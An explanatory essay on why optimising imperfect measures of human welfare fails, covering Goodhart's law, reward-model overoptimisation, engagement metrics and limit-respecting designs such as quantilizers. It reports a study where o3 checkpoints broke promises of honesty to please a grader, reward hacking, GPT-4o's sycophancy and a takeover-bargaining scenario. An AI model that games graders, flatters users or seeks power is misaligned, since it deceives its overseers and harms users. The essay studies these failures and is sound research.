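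Fragility can apply in both directions. If people would find a future full of paperclips worthless, a system that valued only paperclips would find a future full of flourishing people just as worthless. Each side would then have a strong reason to fear the other's success. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this conflict by credibly committing to share power, so that AI systems would have something to lose by fighting. It would also help if each side cared somewhat about what the other wanted. A system that gave human preferences even modest weight might leave people with plenty, especially if they needed only a small share of its resources to live well.

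Carlsmith also gives examples of values that aren't fragile in this way. Someone who only wanted at least one paperclip to exist could be satisfied by almost any future that someone else designed. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might not mind a universe full of paperclips or rocks, because nothing in it would suffer. He also thinks that imagining systems with values as alien as paperclips may exaggerate the problem. If a system tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but understood those words slightly oddly, it's much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before the results became terrible.

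### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even if a machine learns exactly what people value, it may not use that knowledge to benefit them. A con artist may understand what his victims love and fear better than their friends do, and use that understanding to rob them.

Researchers disagree about how far this distinction was part of the original argument. Some say that Yudkowsky and his colleagues always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and worried only that it wouldn't care about them. Others say that in 2009 nobody knew whether a machine could learn such complicated concepts before it became dangerous, and that the success of machine learning has removed much of that worry. On either account, getting a system to pursue the values it understands remains a problem.

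The distinction also affects how to read Marklund and colleagues' bound, which covers only the information in the objective, not what the system has learned about the world. In their model, the designer fixes the objective before the system learns anything. But a designer might be able to use a short objective that refers to the system's later knowledge, such as "do what people would want if they understood the consequences". Most of the detail would then come from the system's understanding of people, much as a guest can ask a good cook for "something I'd like" without writing out a recipe. Marklund and colleagues list learning from the environment as one way to reduce how much the designer must specify in advance.

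Training might make a system pursue a goal that only resembles this objective. One AI system was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. During training, the two goals led to the same behaviour. A similar ambiguity arises when an automatic *grader* scores a language model's work. The model can learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts will get a high score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the model's behaviour won't show which of these it has learned.

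*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or its developer's. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and said that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies were then given the same task. If their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

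They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

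The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. It usually kept its promise in a condition where, according to the documents, the company's leaders would have preferred it to finish the task. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, and sometimes acknowledged that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. So the model could recognise what its developers wanted and still do something else.

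Promises might be a special case, so Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or developers. The versions differed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to preferences in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

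A separate experiment compared an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the one trained to cheat shifted by 86.

These results are strong evidence that training can make a model pursue its grader's approval, but weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers normally add safety training before release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem. A model that seeks approval can behave perfectly whenever it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, so training has nothing to correct. It may misbehave only when the grader is absent, mistaken or no longer able to affect it.

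The same difficulty limits what we can learn by asking a language model what is good for people. Wise answers about friendship, health and freedom would show that the model can identify which answers people consider wise. But it would give those answers whether its goal was people's welfare or only a high score. To tell which goal it had, researchers would have to find cases in which the two goals lead to different actions, as they did with the broken promise.

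## What happens when imperfect welfare measures are optimised

A system that pursues exactly the score its developers chose can still do harm if that score tracks welfare badly. The score may keep rewarding more of something good after the excess becomes harmful, or it may contain errors that a strong search will find.

### Measures that always reward more

Suppose a city pays a contractor for every degree by which it warms the flats of elderly people. The contractor's score rises with the temperature *x* without limit, but the tenants' welfare peaks at some value *x*₀:

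*W*(*x*) = 1 − (*x* − *x*₀)² / *t*²

Here *t* is the tolerance, which is how far the temperature can be from its best value before welfare falls to zero. Say the best temperature is 20 °C and the tolerance is 5 degrees.

| Temperature (°C) | Contractor's score | Tenants' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 22 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | −3 |

The first five degrees help the tenants a great deal. The next five undo that benefit, and the five after that do three times as much harm as the first five did good. Halving the tolerance quadruples the harm from the same overshoot.

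A trial in cold flats wouldn't reveal the problem. If temperatures in the trial ranged evenly from 15 to 20 °C, their correlation with welfare would be 0.97, but it would fall to zero if the range extended evenly to 25 °C. So the city could have excellent evidence for its measure without knowing at what temperature to stop heating the flats.

AI developers have met this problem with the length of answers. They often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, which scores answers to predict which of two a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. They had seen chatbots trained this way give very long answers when people would have preferred a short one.

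### Scores that are partly error

A measure can have the right shape and still be inaccurate. Write the score as *M* = *W* + *X*, where *W* is welfare and *X* is an error that averages zero. If the two are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the average welfare of the options with a score of *m* is

*E*[*W* | *M* = *m*] = *μ* + (*m* − *μ*) × Var(*W*) / (Var(*W*) + Var(*X*))

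where *μ* is the average welfare of all the options and Var is the variance. If welfare and error vary equally, an option that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points above average. Anyone who took the score literally would be disappointed, but a higher score would still mean higher expected welfare. With this kind of error alone, selecting harder never hurts.

Some errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, so height is light-tailed.

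Suppose an option's score is its welfare plus an error, and welfare is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option could score 10 with a welfare of 5 and an error of 5, or with a welfare of 0 and an error of 10. If the error has the same distribution as welfare, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely, because two deviations of 5 are much more likely than one of 10. If instead doubling the size of an error makes it only 16 times rarer, the second combination is about 17,000 times more likely, and the highest scores are almost all error.

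### How hard it is safe to select

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens to a goal when someone keeps only the options that score best on a measure of it. If the measure's error is normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. With exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, a goal that has a maximum improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further selection stops helping but does no harm. In the strong form, which occurs with heavier-tailed error, the goal first improves and then falls back to where it would have been without any selection.

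In the strong form, among the options that score high enough to pass, the better ones can have lower average scores than the worse ones. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, errors that exceed a given threshold are on average 1.67 times as large as the threshold. Suppose an option needs a score of at least 10 to pass. An option worth 0 passes only if its error is at least 10, so the options worth 0 that pass score 16.7 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average error of 15 and score 16 on average.

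When error is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough lower limit of √(1/*ρ*² − 1) on the share of options to keep, where *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, the limit is about half of the options. With 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the best 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the error were normally distributed, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 would stay informative down to roughly the best option in 50 billion. The limit is approximate and assumes that the error is independent of the goal, so it is more useful as a warning than as a rule for setting cut-offs.

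Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked a similar question about the penalty that developers use to keep a chatbot close to the version they started with. Developers usually measure the change with the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed and grows as the chatbot gives answers the original version would rarely have given.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot might behave exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it writes something that the reward model wrongly scores at a million. This raises its average score by 10. If the original version had a one in 10^18 chance of writing such an answer, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. For comparison, writing two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one produces a divergence of 0.19.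 A chatbot can therefore greatly raise its average score with almost no penalty and without becoming more helpful. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic", meaning that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

If the error has light tails and is independent of welfare, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that welfare keeps rising as developers relax the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, does limit how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score, because it penalises making very rare answers common more heavily.

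The heavy-tailed case may not describe the reward models that developers have used so far. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, the scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed, though scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. A chatbot that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They found no sign of the million-point answer, though they couldn't search every possible text.

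### When the worst options have the largest errors

Training chatbots with reward models still goes wrong in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and welfare aren't independent. An exam shows how this could happen. Students who know the subject write answers worth 1 point, and the marker's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. Bluffers write answers worth 0, but some are convincing and others absurd, so the marker's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. To score 10, a knowledgeable student needs an error nine standard deviations above average, while a bluffer needs one only 3.3 standard deviations above. If enough people sit the exam, a bluffer will come top, even though both kinds of error are normally distributed.

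*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for *best-of-n* selection, in which a chatbot writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score's errors are normally distributed and vary most among bad answers, best-of-*n* with a large enough *n* can give worse results than choosing an answer at random. In the paper's simulations, this happened even with measures that ranked answers fairly well overall.

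When a measure's errors depend on the goal, lighter tails can be worse than heavier ones, the reverse of the usual lesson. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a case in which worse options tend to have larger errors. The expected value of the goal among options that score above *m* shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At *m* = 10, this factor is 1/100 if *b* is 3 but 1/10,000 if *b* is 5. They also describe a "benign" form of Goodhart's law, in which the measure's correlation with the goal fades to nothing among the top options but the goal keeps improving, so a fading correlation doesn't by itself show that optimisation has become harmful.

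To see how common the problem is, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including maths, science questions and programming, with 32 checkable answers for each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six failures were all in programming. In one, answer quality clearly rose and then fell, peaking when the chatbot chose between two answers. In three others, quality fell as soon as there was a second answer to choose from.

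This is fairly reassuring about today's reward models under mild selection, but not about more extensive searches. Gui and colleagues also prove that a flaw affecting only the top thousandth of answers will hardly show until the chatbot chooses among about a thousand answers.

### Income and life satisfaction

These flaws explain why a measure that has passed every test in ordinary life can fail once a system optimises it. For example, people with higher incomes usually report being more satisfied with their lives, so a government might use income as a measure of life satisfaction and tell an AI system to raise incomes as far as it can.

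Part of the correlation between income and enjoyment of life may come from good health, which helps people both earn more and enjoy life more. If the system raised incomes by getting ill people to work longer, they would earn more without becoming healthier. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer doesn't make it informative.

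The relationship also may not hold outside the range of the survey. Suppose that each doubling of income adds 0.3 points to life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and that each extra ten hours of work a week takes away 0.2. If nearly everyone in the survey works 40 hours, the second effect can't be estimated from it. A system that moved people to 80 hours at the same hourly wage would double their income, adding 0.3 points, but the extra 40 hours would take away 0.8.

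Finally, the system may change the society that the survey described. A survey compares richer people with poorer people at one point in time. If some of the richer people's extra satisfaction comes from being better off than their neighbours, doubling everyone's income won't produce that part. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that such effects become stronger the more power a system has to transform its surroundings.

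Even without any such change, a rare flaw can stay hidden in ordinary use. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The quality of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer narrowly comes first. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.88, because the bad answer is so rare. Best-of-*n* selection gives these results:

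| Answers to choose from | Chance of ending up with the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

### Over-optimising reward models

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

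The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then usually fell. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to higher peaks. Independent normal error can't explain the fall, since it would let the gold score keep rising. They think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from.

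*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gain at the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this gain by only about 41%.

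Their theory also gives a rule for how hard to optimise. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so for best-of-*n*, doubling the data justifies choosing from roughly twice as many answers. The square-root formula fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested either rule with human judges.

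It is less clear whether more capable systems produce worse results when they optimise bad measures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more, scoring higher on it but producing worse results. In another, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

A gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the best evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training rewarded a proxy for good legal work. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It failed 141 questions that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from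 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, so a client with no legal training might well have preferred them.

### Engagement and approval

Social media companies can't observe their users' welfare, so they have mostly tuned their recommender systems to *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time, shares and replies. People tend to click on things they enjoy, but also on things that make them angry.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' test measure was accurate except that it underestimated the speed of the drift. Across 100,000 possible recommendation algorithms, the measure's correlation with the user's actual satisfaction was 0.8. But the algorithm that scored highest on the measure gave the user a satisfaction of 986, when the best one would have given 56,539. Much of this gap comes from their formula for satisfaction,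 in which missing the user's taste by 0.1 instead of 0.01 removes about 99% of the satisfaction from that recommendation. A real user's satisfaction would presumably fall less sharply.

Evidence from real platforms points in the same direction but is much less dramatic. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, and said its choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. This is a fairly direct test of engagement as a proxy, though it measured reactions to single posts, not how people's lives went.

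Allcott and colleagues (2025) measured well-being itself, but tested whole platforms instead of the way they rank posts. They paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with people who gave it up for only one week. Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These effects are small and may differ outside an election period. We also can't tell from them how much of the harm came from optimising engagement, because people who left also gave up the advertising, arguments and news from their friends.

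Optimising for approval can harm users, although approval seems a better proxy for their welfare than engagement because people give it deliberately. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. The company's standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

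Each thumbs-up may have been sincere. A man who tells a chatbot that he is going to stop taking his medication may be pleased to be called brave, and he rates the answer long before he finds out how stopping affects him. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that large models trained on a bad reward rarely fail completely and more often learn to look good to whoever is judging them. The GPT-4o case fits this description, but OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of the harm the update did, so the case is better evidence of how optimising for approval goes wrong than of how much damage it does.

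### Measures of welfare itself

Governments and researchers have developed measures meant to track welfare more closely than clicks or ratings do. Nobody designed them to withstand a powerful optimiser, and each can be gamed in its own way.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. It has no upper limit, and a higher figure always counts as better. It also counts repairs as production, so a system could raise it by letting bridges decay and then rebuilding them. Two parents could raise it by paying each other for childcare, although their children would get no more care than before.

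Life satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their own lives, often from 0 to 10. Because the scale has a maximum, no single erroneous answer can dominate the average. But an AI system could raise the average by persuading people to expect less, making them afraid to give a low number, or leaving unhappy people out of the survey. If it got everyone to answer 10, researchers could no longer use the survey to distinguish a society where people live well from one where they are afraid to answer honestly.

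Healthy life-years count the years people live, giving less weight to years in poor health. This measure is probably the hardest of the three to manipulate directly, because deaths are harder to fake than opinions. But it rewards safety regardless of what people lose as a result. A system could prevent many accidents and infections by keeping people indoors, and the loss of freedom and company would count only to the extent that it made them ill.

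Researchers have also begun to score AI models on how well they support human flourishing. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) uses 1,229 questions to rate models in seven areas of life, such as relationships, health and meaning. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which works like the product rule for conditions that people need together, so a low score in one area is harder to offset with high scores in the others. A model that scores 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh gets about 66, whereas an ordinary average would give 79. The highest score among the first 28 models was 72.

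However, the benchmark rates a model's writing rather than its effects on readers, and other language models do much of the rating. A developer who trained a model on it could end up with the equivalent of the legal model's jargon, in this case answers that speak warmly about friendship without helping anyone make friends. HumaneBench, also from 2025, tests whether models keep protecting users' well-being when instructed to disregard it, and most of the models tested did not. A model is less likely to pass this test by accident, but the test still covers only the conversation.

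Researchers would have to follow the people who use these systems to find out whether a high score means better lives, and few have done so. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of how AI affects well-being, from a search that ran to the end of 2024. More than half were conceptual and only 28% were quantitative. Hardly any looked at how people felt about their own lives.

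### When imperfect measures improve lives

People have still done a lot of good with imperfect measures. Health ministries and charities have spent decades trying to reduce the share of children who die before age five, a measure that leaves out almost everything that makes a childhood happy. That share has fallen by more than half worldwide since 1990. Rising incomes and better medicine account for some of the fall, but it would be hard to argue that pursuing this target has made children's lives worse.

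Child mortality has several advantages as a measure. It can't fall too far, unlike the temperature of a flat. A country with many child deaths can also prevent a lot of them cheaply, with vaccines and clean water, before it has to sacrifice anything important. And parents know whether their child is alive, so an official who falsifies the figures may be found out.

A measure also doesn't need to be accurate to be useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. The score still ranks every option correctly, so optimising it can't lead anyone to a worse one. Similarly, bathroom scales that read two kilos too heavy still show which of two suitcases is lighter. Errors matter when they favour the options that a search is likely to find.

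Some errors may even be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training, and shows that an answer's place in the ranking isn't enough to determine how much harm an error does. Training can stall for a long time around a bad answer that gets a middling score, even though better answers score higher.

Moderate pressure also helped in most of the experiments. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' study usually rose before it fell, consistent with Goldilocks' Law, and most of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested showed no failure within 32 answers. The case for imperfect measures is therefore strong when people start well short of the best outcome and the search stays close to the conditions in which the measure was tested.

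The case for optimising an imperfect measure is weaker when nobody can tell at what point further optimisation starts to make things worse. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't locate this point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This seems too pessimistic for tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to set a maximum number of answers for each reward model to choose from, then tested it on the other half. In the six combinations that had failed, this maximum raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers.

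They could do this because they knew which answers were correct. Welfare has no equivalent set of known answers, and the harm from a bad measure can take years to show, as the harm from leaded petrol did.

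## Objectives that respect limits

Nobody can say in advance when optimising a measure of welfare will start to do harm. Some researchers therefore want to build a stopping point into the objective, or into the way a system searches for high scores. Most of their designs date from before 2021, and the early tests used tiny simulated worlds. Since 2025, researchers have revived several of these ideas in work on language models.

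### Set points

A set-point objective has a target value instead of a score that always rises, much as the body has a normal temperature. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general form, which comes from a model of how animals regulate needs such as hunger:

−*E*[‖*x* − *x*₀‖^*q*]

Here *x* is a list of variables, *x*₀ is the list of their targets, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. The exponent *q* is at least 1. If *q* is 2, being four degrees from the target is penalized 16 times as much as being one degree from it.

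Suppose the city stops paying the contractor for every degree of warmth and instead pays for keeping the flats close to a target temperature. The contractor no longer has a reason to heat them to 30 °C. The city may still choose the wrong target, but the mistake does limited damage. If it chooses 22 °C when 20 °C is best, the tenants' welfare settles at 0.84 out of 1, however hard the contractor works.

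Set points can fail in a less obvious way. Like the AI system that had to make 15 widgets, a heating system could always score slightly better by making its results less variable, so it might keep thickening the walls. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* addresses a similar worry about walls by arguing that a system should have many objectives, with diminishing returns on the means it uses to pursue them. The system would then lose more by neglecting everything else than it gained from ever thicker walls. But this protects only what the objectives cover. If none of them covers the river, the system could still drain it to mix concrete.

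### How language models handle set points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to such limits over a long run. In the simplest test, the model had to keep a number near a target. On each turn it chose how much to add, and the number also drifted up or down at random. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added, but whenever the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each took every test ten times, for 100 turns each time.

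Both models usually managed one number well. With two, they often started well and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to a number with a target of 100 until the number was 10,978 too high. On the second-to-last turn, the model earned 325 points for adding 325 units, and its penalty was 109,840 points. It had access to both figures. Adding nothing would have been better, and the models did that without trouble when they had only one number to manage.

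Another test used diminishing returns instead of targets. The model divided ten units each turn between two goods, and the value of each good grew with the logarithm of its total. One run with Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. By then, ten more units of the second would have been worth nearly seven times as much as ten more of the first. Telling the models to balance the goods improved the results but didn't prevent the failures.

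Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy their own recent moves instead of following the instructions, or training that adds rewards together may have taught them to keep increasing one reward without limit. The tests can't distinguish between these. The paper is weak evidence about current models because it tested two small models from 2024 and describes kinds of failure without giving failure rates.

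It also doesn't test training with set points, because the models saw these rewards only in their prompts. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training language models on such rewards directly, with set points for needs that people can have enough of and diminishing returns for everything else. The hope is that a system with enough of one thing will start pursuing another.

### Making shortfalls count for more

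Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a compromise between adding scores together and judging an outcome by its lowest score. In their most successful version, each good has a score *x*, where zero is neutral, and the system adds up the values of

*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above zero

*f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*) if *x* is zero or below

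Suppose one plan scores 5 on the first good and −3 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. With plain addition, the first plan ranks higher, with a total of 2 against 1. With soft maximin, the second plan ranks higher, with 0.8 against −17.3, because the first plan's −3 is converted to −19.1 before the scores are added.

This verdict depends on the units. If someone switches from centimetres to metres, every score is divided by 100. The totals become 0.018 for the first plan and 0.010 for the second, so the lopsided plan wins. This happens because the curve is almost straight near zero, so soft maximin behaves like plain addition there.

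The same weakness appeared in the experiments. In one, an agent had to go through doors to reach a goal. This took six moves if it left the doors open and eight if it closed them. The agent received one score for speed and another that fell while a door was open. After training, the soft-maximin agent closed the doors and got the best result, 43 points. An agent that added the two scores left the doors open and got 25. But when Smith and colleagues made the score for open doors 100 times smaller, the soft-maximin agent left the doors open too.

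In a harder task, the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. Soft maximin averaged about 4 points out of 40, but reached 40 when the score for moving the box was ten times larger. An older method reached 40 without this change. That method counts speed only after the safety score passes a threshold, which someone has to choose.

Soft maximin does not protect a good that the designers forgot to include in the objective. If the recommender system's objective contained only revenue and engagement, soft maximin would balance those two and still drive community well-being to zero.

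### Risk-averse AI systems

A newer proposal applies diminishing returns to the resources that an AI system controls, whatever its goals are. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill recommend training systems to value wealth *w* roughly according to

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where a larger *α* means that extra money loses its value sooner. However rich the system gets, *u* never exceeds 1.

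Suppose *α* is 0.01 per dollar, and a system with bad goals thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. Success is worth at most 1 to it and failure is worth 0, so the attempt is worth at most 0.5. People offer to pay it for cooperating instead, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will keep their word. A payment of $394 is enough to make cooperating the better option. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. At the same odds, a system that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of the universe.

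The plan fails if the system is more confident of winning than of being paid. At a 52% chance of success, no payment would be large enough to persuade it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems might be this confident, and hope that earlier, weaker ones would take the deal and help make later ones safe. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. If *α* were 1, the system would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

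Critics object that people may want an AI system to care about resources, for example if it has the expensive job of coordinating a worldwide slowdown in AI development. They also doubt that a system's caution about money would fit with sensible goals of its own. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its defenders replied that training is worth having as one of several defences if it is likely enough to work, even if it isn't certain to.

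That seems a fair reply, but risk aversion addresses only part of the problem. It gives a system a reason not to gamble on seizing power, but no reason to leave water in the river if taking it is safe and nobody objects.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another family of designs limits the search instead of the score. A *satisficer* accepts any action that scores above a certain level. Building a second, more powerful system that maximises the score would also pass that level, so a satisficer could accept it. Aspiration-based agents aim for an average result within a stated range. If that range included 15 widgets, an agent already averaging 15 would gain nothing by making its output less variable, but it would also have no reason to prefer making exactly 15 to tossing a coin between making none and making 30.

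Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

In the electricity grid example from the discussion of Goldilocks' Law, a maximiser always picks the one option in a million that scores highest but destroys the grid. If *q* is 0.1, a quantilizer picks at random from the 100,000 highest-scoring options, so it destroys the grid once in 100,000 tries on average and otherwise repairs a fault. The average true value is almost 0.80, compared with about 0.68 at the best level of optimisation pressure found earlier.

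The general guarantee follows from one fact. A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if ordinary actions do an average amount of harm *k* that the score leaves out, then

expected harm ≤ *k* / *q*

When *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the ordinary actions, and when *q* is 0.01, at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that when nobody knows which actions are harmful, quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps harm within these limits.

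The cap also closes the loophole in the KL penalty. In that example, a chatbot raised the chance of one absurdly overrated answer from 1 in 10^18 to 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could raise it only to 1 in 10^16. Best-of-*n* selection similarly makes no answer more than *n* times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee weakens if the score also leaves out good effects, and disappears if those effects have no upper limit. Suppose a nurse ordinarily spends half her working hours on careful checks, which do 10 points of unmeasured good, and half on rushed work, which does 10 points of unmeasured harm. The unmeasured effects average zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the score is the number of patients seen, a quantilizer picks only the rushed hours.

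Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score and a set of human demonstrations. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the score exploited the flaw and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 was also much better at hopping than an agent that simply imitated people, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

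A long series of choices is a harder problem. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual steps in a row, and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one. The person would take all five once in 10 billion tries. If each step scores higher than the alternatives, a quantilizer that makes every choice separately, with *q* at 0.01, will take all five every time. In its summary, MIRI likewise warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the theory to decisions with many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm for them, at least when the number of possible situations is finite.

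A quantilizer's safety also depends heavily on its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a big heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Even ordinary actions aren't always safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves theorems about power-seeking that cover quantilizers, among other decision rules. If most of the high-scoring ordinary actions involve gaining power, a quantilizer will usually gain power too.

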